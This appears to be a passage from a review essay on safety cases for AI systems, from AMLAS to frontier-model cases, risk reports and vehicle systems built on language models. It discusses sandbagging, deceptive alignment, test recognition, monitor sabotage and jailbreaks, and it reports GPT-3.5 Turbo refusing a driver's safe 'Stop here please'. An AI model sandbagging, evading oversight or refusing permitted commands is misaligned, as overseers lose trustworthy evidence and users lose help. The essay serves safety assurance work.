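None of these replies provides strong assurance for a model released for general use, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept this. A request to rewrite a text may come from someone improving their English or someone hiding plagiarism, and a guard cannot distinguish the two. They conclude that general rules built into a guard cannot assure a general-purpose tool, because applying the rules correctly depends on knowing the context. They recommend that providers give integrators ways to add their own guards. This approach again covers only bounded uses, and people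 who use a public assistant directly do not get such protection.

Bloomfield and Rushby also wrote that language models have no model of the world and should be expected to fail often. The best models now fail far less often than those of 2024. This improvement weakens Bloomfield and Rushby's description of the models more than their argument for guards, which is based on the difficulty of proving that dangerous failures are rare.

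### Safety cases linked to live measurements

A guard's records can help keep a safety case up to date. In a dynamic safety case, the team attaches a measurement and a limit to each claim whose truth may change during operation. If the measurement crosses the limit, the team treats the claim as unsupported until someone investigates, and the system may switch to a safer mode in the meantime.

Suppose the voyage planner's safety case assumes that the chart check rejects no more than 1% of plans, and the usual rate is 0.5%. If an update raises the rate to 2%, rejections per 1,000 plans will rise from about five to about 20. A fleet that makes 50 plans a day would see this increase within 20 days. The team could then return to the previous version while it looked for the cause.

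Rare failures are much harder to track. The same fleet would need 200 days to make 10,000 plans. If the rate of unsafe voyages doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the expected number of failures over that time would rise from one to two, and an observed change that small could easily be chance. Live measurements are therefore most useful for tracking common warning signs, such as rejected plans, and only if the team has reason to think those signs precede serious failures.

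Some evidence suggests that engineers can build such systems. Paterson and colleagues describe a framework by Denney and Pai that includes measurements and ways to recover. Denney and Pai demonstrated it on uncrewed systems that use neural networks to taxi autonomously. Lee and colleagues describe a proposal by Cârlan and others for frontier models, which links claims to safety performance indicators and partly automates revisions to the safety case. Its demonstration used a template for a safety case about cyber risks. Neither demonstration is evidence that a dynamic safety case prevents accidents over years of use. The prostate cancer study is closer to everyday practice, but people revised its hazards and risk ratings by hand.

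A provider of a popular general-use model has much more data than the shipping fleet. With the 100 million requests a day of the earlier example, the same doubling could show up within a day if the provider recognised the failures. But automated review can miss even serious events. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's first automated search for intrusions scanned 141,000 test transcripts and missed the fourth case. The company later extended the search to 481 million transcripts and found no cases beyond the four.

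## Safety cases written for frontier models

A frontier safety case concerns a highly capable general-purpose model and usually a severe harm, such as a major cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. The researchers who propose these cases build the argument around why a given harm would not happen, instead of following the model from requirements to deployment. A provider can make this argument without a list of intended uses.

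### Four reasons a harm might not happen

In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the possible reasons for judging an AI system safe into four types. They consider only catastrophes, such as those causing thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

- **Inability.** The system could not cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
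- **Control.** The system could not cause the catastrophe given the safeguards around it.
- **Trustworthiness.** The system could cause the catastrophe, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- **Deference.** Credible AI advisers judge that the system is safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models become more capable.

An inability argument uses a worst case in place of an operating domain. If a model can't help with an attack even without restrictions, the provider doesn't need to know who will use it or for what. The argument can therefore cover a model that anyone may download.

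Control arguments depend on the setting, much like the argument for the output filter around the sign detector. The developer assumes that some users, or some copies of the model, will try the best available way to cause harm. A red team then plays the attacker and looks for ways past the safeguards. Such arguments work mainly for models that the provider runs itself, because people who download a model can remove many of its safeguards.

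A trustworthiness argument has to show that a model's behaviour in tests will carry over to use, which raises all the difficulties of verification. Deferring to AI advisers doesn't avoid the problem, because the developer first needs a trustworthiness argument for the advisers. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example arguments for practicality, strength and how well they would work for very powerful systems. None received full marks on all three.

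"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" sets out six steps for assembling a case. The developer defines everything it wants to deploy, including models, software and staff, and then names the unacceptable outcomes. It justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders can't steal the model. It then divides the system into subsystems, assesses each one alone, and assesses how they could cause harm together. The aim is to show that the probability of catastrophe during a stated "deployment window" is below a limit such as 0.1%. The developer has to assess the combined risk because twenty routes to harm with a probability of 0.01% each could add up to 0.2%, twice the limit.

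The early steps resemble AMLAS scoping and its log of deployment assumptions, but no step covers the choice of data or the training process.

### Training as description

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four components of a frontier safety case: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. It also distinguishes a safety case from a company's safety framework, which is a policy for all the company's models and typically sets the capability thresholds. A safety case concerns one system and must justify the thresholds as well as show that the system is below them.

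Their illustrative sketch describes the model and its training under scope, to identify the system. The model has a trillion parameters, and its developer pretrained it on web text using 10²⁶ operations, then fine-tuned it on human feedback. The evidence consists of a risk identification report, expert consultation, evaluation results, a report from outside red-teamers and a forecast of later improvements, none of which comes from decisions made during training.

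The sketch also sets the objective of keeping the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million per year. By the rule used earlier for failure rates, demonstrating this from operating experience alone would require about 30 million years without such an event. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses a qualitative objective instead, "no unacceptable risk", because nobody can yet evaluate quantitative thresholds reliably. That is more honest, but the developer and the reviewer still have to agree on which risks are acceptable.

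### An inability argument about cyberattacks

Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), set out an inability argument in Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation. The argument starts from a threat model and ends with a claim about the released system.

In the threat model, the developer separates conventional attacks from novel ones and describes each conventional attack by its attacker, method and target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the AI model can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier of attacker.

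Evaluators can't let people attack a real power station, so they use capture-the-flag exercises as proxy tasks, in which the solver has to find a hidden string in a target system. Separate sets of exercises test finding weaknesses and exploiting them. To interpret the scores, evaluators need to know how non-experts and apprentices perform with only an internet search.

In an evaluation, non-experts may attempt tasks with the model's help, or the model may attempt them as an agent. The evaluators have to show that they got the model's best performance, by improving prompts, adding tools and fine-tuning until further effort gains little. They also have to consider sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly.

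The developer leaves a margin by setting the threshold low enough that somewhat better tools, or an attacker's private training data, would not immediately make the model dangerous.

If every result is below the threshold, the developer claims that the model can't do the proxy tasks well enough, and so can't provide the help described in the threat model. It repeats this argument for the other threat models it has selected.

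Suppose, for illustration, that non-experts solve 10 out of 100 tasks unaided and apprentices solve 40. The developer sets the threshold at 30, and non-experts with the model solve 18, which is 12 points below it. If the tasks are a random sample of the relevant work, 18 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate as high as 27%, so the developer can rely on a margin of only about three points.

The traceability is much the same as in AMLAS, with a threat model leading to a threshold and the threshold to a test result. However, careless testing supports an inability argument, which depends on the model failing, whereas it tends to count against a carmaker's safety claim, which depends on the detector succeeding. Goemans and colleagues recognise that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on, and they suggest outside validation of the choice.

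They also advise developers to begin with the easiest threat models, since a model that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to be a concern under the others. This is reasonable for human attackers, whose skills mostly build on one another, but less safe for language models, which can solve very hard problems and still fail questions that people find easy. A model might also give a novice little help while saving an expert weeks of work.

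For novel attacks, which have no proxy tasks, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring, a plan for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. They note that this could fail because harm could come faster than the response, or because a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product. The emergency plan would not work for a downloaded model.

The proposals keep some parts of the AMLAS lifecycle and replace or omit others:

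| AMLAS stage | Nearest element in the frontier proposals | Present, replaced or absent? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Threat models | Replaced, with worst-case use instead of a stated operating domain |
| Requirements | Capability thresholds on proxy tasks | Replaced, with limits on what the model can do |
| Data | A description of the pretraining data | Absent as evidence |
| Learning | A description of training | Absent as evidence; developers use fine-tuning as a test method |
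| Verification | Capability evaluations | Present, but a low score supports safety |
| Deployment | Monitoring, emergency plans and conditions for a new case | Present |

### Why inability arguments expire

An inability argument can weaken even if the model's parameters never change, because people find better prompts and write better software around the model. A sign detector, by contrast, doesn't become less safe when someone builds a better one. To account for this weakening, Clymer and colleagues require the developer to argue that the model will remain incapable throughout the deployment window. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the case includes a buffer for one year of expected improvement in prompting and software, and another for further training. Once the model's development exceeds these buffers, the developer has to prepare a new case.

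In the illustration above, the three-point margin lasts three months if better tools let non-experts solve one more task each month, and six weeks if tools improve twice as fast.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises behind many safety cases for frontier models. One is that a model that shows no sign of a capability in tests probably can't cause harm with it. The other is that evaluators will see warning signs before a dangerous capability arrives. Both premises require tests that the newest models can still fail, so the argument becomes harder to sustain as models improve.

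Such tests are becoming scarce. METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release but could not use the results to set an upper bound on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). It still judged the model probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the trend of earlier models. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

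When a test can no longer set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, the developer can write harder tasks, which takes time, or argue from trends and expert judgement. The remaining option is to argue that the model is adequately controlled or can be trusted, instead of claiming that it is incapable of causing harm. Those arguments need stronger evidence about safeguards and the model's dispositions. Training records would help most with the evidence about dispositions.

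### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that these cases rest on tests of a finished model, which is also the point behind their comparison with aircraft engines. Clymer and colleagues say that they focus on deployment decisions and that others could adapt the method to training. The table above largely supports Feakins and colleagues, since none of the evidence in these cases comes from the data or learning stages.

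Feakins and colleagues also find the hazard analysis weak. Developers have long recognised that giving a system the wrong goal is a hazard. Feakins and colleagues ask whether, if only catastrophes count, a wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who decides. Counting only catastrophes also leaves out lesser harms, such as the psychological effects of a model that flatters its users. A company may reasonably write a safety case about catastrophes alone, as long as nobody reads it as a claim that the model is safe in general.

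The complaint about notation is only partly justified. The cyber template links evidence directly to its claim about novel attacks, with no argument between them, and Feakins and colleagues say that this omits a core part of the method. But Kelly's example of the industrial press also links a fault tree and test results directly to a claim, and the diagram that Feakins and colleagues drew themselves links evidence in the same way. The problem is that the template's evidence doesn't match its claim, because monitoring can show that the developer would notice a novel attack, but not that the model poses no unacceptable risk of one. Writing out the argument would have exposed this gap.

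Feakins and colleagues also object to the suggestion by Clymer and colleagues that reviewers read each safety case alongside an opposing "risk case", as in a trial. They point out that the risk case's inventors meant it to replace the safety case, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected it. An opposing argument could still be useful for AI, where reviewers may know much less than the developer.

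Researchers outside the York group share some of these concerns. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most AI risk standards predate frontier models, and that emerging safety practices often conflict with established risk management. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* makes a similar complaint about company frameworks. It also weakens the comparison with aircraft by noting that in mature fields, the system under assessment can't actively subvert the assessment, for example by pretending to be less capable than it is.

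To show an alternative, Feakins and colleagues drew a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The case covers two hazardous events: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Each event has separate branches for development, deployment and the period after deployment.

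Their worked example of reducing the weapons risk begins with the pretraining data, which they think is too large for developers to clear completely of dangerous material. The developer then trains the model on human feedback, adds training in reasoning about safety rules, and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The developer must also accept any side effects, such as more flattery. The example shows where evidence from development would go in the argument, but not that a provider could produce enough of it. The evidence in the diagram comes from published research, not from records of a particular model.

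### Replies to the critique

The UK institute's proposals are less confined to deployment than the critique suggests. Its *Safety cases at AISI* defines a safety case as an argument about a particular "training or deployment context". *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) includes a pretraining safety case among the possible parts of a safety case. A companion article, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues), describes a case that evolves during development. Engineers might consult it, for example, when deciding whether to fine-tune a model to refuse requests about stealing from a bank.

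Feakins and colleagues object that a separate safety case for pretraining would divide a process whose steps depend on one another. But AMLAS, also from York, has a separate argument for each of its six stages. Dividing the process does no harm if later arguments are explicit about what they take from earlier ones. A more serious limitation is that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system, according to Buhl, Hilton and colleagues.

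A pretraining case could still make useful claims. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists facts that a company could share before a training run, including:

- how much computation it expects to use;
- whether the data include biological sequences, and what it has done to prevent poisoning;
- what capability level it expects, and whether that approaches a risk threshold.

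A developer could use these to argue that it is safe to begin the run, because it expects the model to stay below a threshold and will stop for tests if progress is faster than expected. It could not use them to argue that the finished model will be safe for every use. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a related approach, in which Anthropic argued that its assessment of sabotage risk from two Claude models would also apply to future models within a stated scope.

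The best defence of the frontier proposals is that developers can only discover many capabilities after training. A hazard log written beforehand could not list them all, so hazard analysis must continue after training and some of the argument has to wait for tests. But developers should still provide some earlier evidence, including development records. In their filtering experiments, O'Brien and colleagues removed a specified kind of knowledge from the data before training began. A provider can also record what it rewarded during training without knowing what the model will be able to do. Companies can test partly trained models too, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists evaluations during training among the usual commitments.

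According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that has to conclude that a system is safe may look for support and overlook contrary signs. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That answers the objection in principle, but the Nimrod review found that experienced engineers could also fall into the habit of looking for support and overlooking contrary signs.

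Greenblatt also doubts that companies will make high-assurance cases for the most powerful systems. They would have to rule out hidden bad intentions in the model and protect it from theft by the most capable states. Less careful competitors might overtake a company that waited until it could do both. This is a prediction about incentives, so better notation or hazard analysis wouldn't refute it. It is, however, a reason to prefer documents in which companies can honestly report a high risk over documents that must end in approval.

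### What companies published and did in 2026

Anthropic's risk reports come closest to a published safety case. The core argument in the misalignment section of its August *Risk Report* (2026) has eight numbered claims, which combine three of the four types of argument. The claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities is a form of inability argument. Other claims concern trustworthiness, such as that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Claims about mitigating harm provide the control argument. The claim that the threat modelling is sufficient corresponds to the assumption in older safety cases that engineers have identified all credible hazards.

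The report also uses evidence from development. Four smaller claims support its conclusion about pervasive misalignment, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the processes used to train the models in question, and an alignment assessment of those models. This evidence covers the learning and verification stages, and the sections on monitoring cover deployment. The report therefore partly meets what Feakins and colleagues asked for.

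Based on its training processes alone, however, Anthropic concludes that such misalignment is only "somewhat unlikely". It judges it "very unlikely" after combining all four kinds of evidence, and combining them works best if they don't share a weakness. If models recognise tests, the experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment could both be too favourable. Anthropic lists this as a limitation.

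A safeguard can also fail without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a blogger's commentary, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which filter dangerous content, and revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. Any control argument that relied on those classifiers was weaker than it appeared during that period.

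Outside reviewers have examined other parts of the reports more critically. Anthropic argued in its February report that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, assessed the August version and agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

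Anthropic's public report stated that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by the threshold factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. That estimate is only 1.5% below the threshold and its uncertainty is much larger than that, so it can't support a claim that the threshold had not been met. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

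The reviewers' access varied. METR saw extensive internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing it as confidential information that could help other developers. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of their review but made no redactions. Readers can therefore follow the structure of Anthropic's argument and learn what outside reviewers concluded, but they can't check some of the most important evidence.

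METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the misalignment risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It is an outside assessment of internal deployment rather than a developer's safety case, but it shows that one assessor can examine several companies.

Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon contains evidence that a safety case could use. For example, Google tested whether the model would sabotage safety monitoring when tempted, and found that it did not. Most of this evidence belongs to the verification stage. The report also provides evidence from the learning stage by describing a run that accidentally penalised the model's written reasoning, although this was a small experiment and did not involve the released model. The report is better described as a record of tests and safeguards than as a safety case, because a safety case would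 also need an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable given these results.

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. This evidence came from verification of a trained model. The episode shows that test results can lead a company to stop a release, which counts somewhat against the expectation that companies will always go ahead. However, this was a release decision rather than a safety case, and it does not show that OpenAI had a full argument for the models it did release. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

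The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out something much closer to a safety case. Companies that sign its safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a model report before they put a model with systemic risk on the market. In the report, they must justify why the risks are acceptable, including their safety margins, and state foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. They must also describe how they trained and evaluated the model and what safeguards they use. The required evidence therefore extends from development to deployment, although companies don't have to trace each training decision to a hazard. They also don't have to publish the full report, so a carmaker that builds on the model may never see the argument.

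## Published attempts to assure systems built on foundation models

An integrator must write its own safety case even if it never sees its provider's. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, warn that the development of general-purpose models can be too complex for established assurance methods, which assume a specific context. The most direct test of transfer would be an AMLAS safety case for a language model, but nobody appears to have published one as of December 2026. The published attempts instead borrow parts of the older frameworks, and nearly all concern a bounded use.

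### A car that takes spoken commands

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, 2026) presents a safety argument for the design of Talk2Drive, open-source software for controlling a car by voice. The argument is written in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). In Talk2Drive, a speech recogniser, Whisper, turns the driver's words into text. A language model reads the text with a prompt for the current setting (highway, intersection or parking) and chooses a script that makes the car change speed, change lane or stop.

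The argument concerns one hazardous event, delayed steering, and two possible causes. One is latency, the time the system takes to respond, which the team handles under ISO 21448. The other is value misalignment, which comes from ISO/PAS 8800. That document describes value alignment as AI behaviour "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system". It covers the subject in a few short sections and suggests five methods, which the team matched to techniques for language models:

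| Method in ISO/PAS 8800 | Nearest technique for a language model |
|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Evaluations by the provider, or by the carmaker in the vehicle |
| Ethical framework | Published frameworks for arguing that an AI system is ethically acceptable |
| Value specification | A system prompt that tells the model how to behave |
| Reward modelling | Further training on human or AI feedback |
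| Robustness testing | Tests of the model on a well-defined task |

A carmaker that rents a closed model can run the tests and write the prompt, but reward modelling is expensive and mostly controlled by the provider. The prompt is weak protection because it relies on the model to limit its own outputs, and nobody has shown that prompting works as a safeguard in a safety-critical vehicle.

The definition also combines two problems, one much harder than the other. An engineer can turn "expected human intent" into a requirement, for example that the car must stop when the driver asks and it is safe to do so. "Human values" has no comparable measure, so a team could follow all five suggestions without knowing whether it had met the definition.

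Feakins and colleagues then tested four models on 30 commands, 10 for each setting. For each model, a person spoke all 30 commands into a laptop. The team compared the scripts the models chose with those chosen by simple keyword rules.

| Model | Mean response time (seconds) | Longest response (seconds) | Agreement with the keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.83 | 4.62 | 17 of 30 |
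| GPT-5.2 | 3.09 | 4.55 | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.65 | 5.24 | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.50 (language model only) | 105.07 | 19 of 30 |

A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 93 metres in GPT-5.2's average response time and more than 3 kilometres in Gemini's longest. Part of the delay comes from speech recognition, which took between 1.19 and 1.63 seconds on average, so the car would travel at least 36 metres even if the language model answered instantly.

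The team judges most of these delays too long for safe steering. It also concludes that models that reason at length before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars, but it tested only one such model and abandoned an attempt to test another, which is limited evidence for so broad a conclusion. Whether a three-second delay is dangerous depends on the command. It may be acceptable for a request to drive less aggressively, provided other software handles emergencies. A complete case would derive a maximum delay for each manoeuvre, as AMLAS derives a detection distance from a car's speed and braking.

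The most striking failure came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model. When the driver said "Stop here please", it replied that it could not assist with that request. The other three models chose to stop. It is easy to write an ordinary requirement limiting such refusals, like the earlier limit on unusable answers from the sign detector, without first settling what human values are.

Some failures began before the language model received any text. In the Claude run, Whisper returned nothing for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the model chose to move left. In the Gemini run, Whisper transcribed "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" as "you", and the model still chose to stop, which happened to be right. A conventional check that rejects empty or garbled text would prevent some of these errors, whichever language model the carmaker used.

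The agreement scores do not measure correctness. For "Please speed up", for example, the keyword rules change to the left lane, and all four models did the same. The models also received different transcriptions of the same commands, so the scores are a poor way to rank the models. Feakins and colleagues claim only that these failures can happen, and 30 commands are enough to show that. But the refusal concerned stopping, while their argument concerns delayed steering, so a full case would need a separate branch for the refusal.

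GSN, the breakdown by hazard and the treatment of latency carried over to Talk2Drive. The team added three failure modes to analyse: refusals, actions based on badly transcribed speech, and unsuitable types of action (such as a lane change in response to a request about speed). It marked parts of the argument as incomplete, including the part about how a safety monitor would work. Marking these gaps is a good use of a safety case, because a carmaker can see what it would have to solve before putting the feature on the road.

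### Accepting and rejecting instructions in SimLingo

SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, gives a foundation model more control. It takes camera images and written instructions and produces driving actions and a commentary on them. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called RAISE and uses it to write a safety case for SimLingo. Yu works at York University in Canada, which is unrelated to the University of York, where AMLAS originated.

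RAISE starts with hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), a method carmakers already use. The team listed five functions of SimLingo, including processing camera images, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions. It also listed nine driving situations, such as overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection. It then considered what would happen in each situation if a function failed, and rated how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. Finally, it set a safety goal for each of the most serious hazards.

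Yu and colleagues extended this analysis with "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car accepts a safe instruction. They also wrote two reusable GSN patterns, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. The analyst fills in the patterns for each situation and breaks the goals down until existing documents or system outputs can support them.

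The pair of patterns is useful because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the rejection goal. The case needs limits on both wrongly accepted and wrongly refused instructions. Someone must also decide which instructions are dangerous, which depends on the scene. For example, "reverse" is safe in an empty car park but dangerous with a child behind the car.

Yu and colleagues argue that earlier safety cases for self-driving systems, such as the one for the QCar, are unsuitable for this kind of model because they do not address hazards from user instructions. Those cases omit such hazards because neither the QCar nor SMIRK takes instructions from a passenger. RAISE still uses HARA and GSN and still divides claims by hazard and situation, and it mostly adds content for a new kind of input. The work is therefore stronger evidence that the earlier cases were incomplete for SimLingo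 than that their methods were unsuitable.

Even the safe events may not have needed a new step. HARA analyses what happens when a function fails, so if the team had listed "follow safe instructions" as a function, it would have analysed wrongful refusals in the usual way. RAISE, by contrast, gives safe events no risk rating, so an analyst would record that the car should obey "Stop here please" but would not rate the harm if it refused. The team says the car should accept safe instructions because it must reach its destination without collecting too many penalty points. That reason makes sense in a driving simulator but understates the danger of a refusal on a real road.

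The safety case's top claim, that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, is limited to CARLA, a widely used driving simulator in which other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. Applying the claim to a road would require showing that the results carry over to real cameras, brakes and people. The case also does not measure how often SimLingo obeys a dangerous instruction. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and hostile instructions to future work, although these are among the main new hazards of accepting free text.

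*Lumos* (2025) presents a programming language that can produce some of the missing measurements. It is used to describe a large family of prompts, draw random samples from it and calculate statistical bounds on how a model behaves. In one test, the vision-language model Qwen-VL gave incorrect and unsafe responses with a probability of at least 90% when asked about right turns in the rain. Such a bound could support or defeat a goal in a RAISE argument. However, it applies only to the family of prompts described, and a bad answer from the model may not cause a crash in a car with other protections.

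### An AI reviewer for government tenders

Many language-model tasks have no agreed right answer, whereas SimLingo's designers can define a collision. Lee and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, give this lack of agreement as one reason for revising classical safety cases. They say the classical approach assumes that a system built to its design behaves as specified and that engineers have analysed all the hazards. Foundation models undermine both assumptions, because developers discover capabilities after training and behaviour depends on prompts and tools that may change later.

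Lee and colleagues' account is partly too broad. Narrow neural networks are also hard to interpret and have no complete written specification, and AMLAS already deals with this through data requirements and tests. Lee and colleagues also accept that traditional safety cases have long handled probabilities, human operators and gradual changes in use. They argue more precisely that with foundation models, more of the uncertainty remains after the design is finished, so the team has to keep adding evidence.

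One paper reviews 112 studies and develops reusable patterns for four situations: hazards that emerge during testing, tasks without a right answer, systems that keep changing, and decisions based on numerical thresholds. It applies the pattern for tasks without a right answer to a pilot system for judging bids for government contracts. Two people normally score each bid independently, but in the pilot GPT-4o replaced one of them. Its prompt contained the bid and the scoring criteria. The team did not train the model on past decisions, because this could have raised its agreement with human reviewers without improving its judgement.

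The main claim is that a person working with the AI is at least as safe, fair and reliable as two people. The team tested it on 200 synthetic bids. Inconsistency averaged 3.0% between two people and 2.8% between a person and the AI, which gives

marginal risk = 2.8% − 3.0% = −0.2 percentage points.

The evidence is too limited to support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that an agency can safely adopt the system alongside human reviewers or as a partial replacement for them. If the percentages are shares of bids, the AI's advantage is less than half a bid out of 200, and the 95% upper bound on its inconsistency is slightly above the 5% limit the team had set. If they are average differences between scores, the bound depends on how much the scores vary, which the team does not report.

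The limit is unclear because the team defines it as the largest acceptable difference between the two arrangements, but then compares it with the AI arrangement's own rate of 2.8%. A 5-point limit on the difference would allow inconsistency to reach 8%, far above the human rate of 3%. Even a 5% limit on the rate would allow the AI arrangement to be noticeably worse than the human one, which conflicts with the claim that it is no worse.

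Agreement is also a poor measure of safety or fairness, because two reviewers who share a bias against small suppliers will agree. The team says it measured fairness and the quality of the justifications, but it reports figures only for inconsistency. Tests on synthetic bids are weak evidence of how the system would handle real bids with hidden instructions to the AI, which suppliers would have an obvious motive to include.

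The form of the safety case transferred easily. The claims, arguments and evidence have their usual roles, and comparison with existing practice was already an option in AMLAS. The argument is based only on a comparison of results, so it needs no evidence about GPT-4o's pretraining, but the agency would have to repeat the comparison after an update.

### AMLAS inside a whole-system case

A comparison of outputs leaves open how evidence about the model fits with evidence about the people and software around it. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a structure for the whole. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The team includes several of the people who developed AMLAS, and the structure has four modules, each with its own argument:

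- **Ethics.** The benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among those affected.
- **System safety.** The whole system, such as a vehicle or a clinical service, stays safe both inside its operating context and when it leaves it.
- **Purpose-specific model.** A model trained for one job meets the safety requirements that the system gives it. This module uses the six stages of AMLAS.
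- **General-purpose model.** The model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes.

The ethics argument rests on one or more system arguments, each of which rests on one or more model arguments. The system module can reduce the demands on a model. For example, a monitor that stops a drone's AI from ordering sudden changes of direction lowers the risk of collision, so the model argument can be less demanding.

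A sepsis example shows what the AMLAS module can do when a team controls training. A reinforcement-learning model recommended doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Sudden changes in dose can be dangerous, and the model recommended them in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The team added a penalty for large changes to the loss function, changed the model's inputs and retrained it. The rate fell to 8%, still more than twice the clinicians' rate. The team could trace the hazard to a specific term in the loss function, which an integrator that rents a language model cannot do.

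For general-purpose models, Habli and colleagues replace the six stages with an argument adapted from Clymer and colleagues. It covers each capability using the same four types of argument (inability, control, trustworthiness and deference). Habli and colleagues mainly add that the developer has to define "unacceptable outcomes" and what makes an AI adviser credible, and they connect the argument to the system and ethics modules. The evidence comes mainly from evaluations, audits and red-teaming, so this module has the same weakness that Feakins and colleagues criticise in frontier safety cases.

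A sign detector built on a vision-language model would need both model arguments. The BIG diagram includes an optional link between them, but Habli and colleagues do not specify what evidence it should carry. The AMLAS module would show that the fine-tuned detector finds enough signs, and the general-purpose module would address capabilities such as helping with weapons or hiding behaviour from testers. Both modules could omit a tendency to obey writing on a van, unless the integrator's hazard analysis found it.

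The structure still helps because it gives a team a place to record such a gap and a line of responsibility from the model to the people affected. Habli and colleagues advise providers to ensure that models do not hide behaviour or undermine oversight in any context, and advise integrators to assess safety once they know the context. This follows McDermid and colleagues' distinction between upstream and downstream safety. The one example for the general-purpose module is a pre-deployment evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the UK and US AI safety institutes, which found that the model could help with harmful requests when testers used jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat its safeguards). The evaluation provides evidence for one branch of an argument, and Habli and colleagues themselves call for case studies on actual systems.

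### Waymo's foundation model

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, already carries passengers in cars whose software derives from a foundation model. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes the design and the safety measures around it. Waymo wrote this account itself for a general audience, and it is much less detailed than a safety case.

The Waymo Foundation Model has two parts that interpret the scene. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. The other is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on its own driving data. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. The lanes beside it may be clear, but the vision-language model can recognise the danger and prompt the car to take another route. A third part, the decoder, uses both interpretations to predict how other road users will move and to plan the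 car's path.

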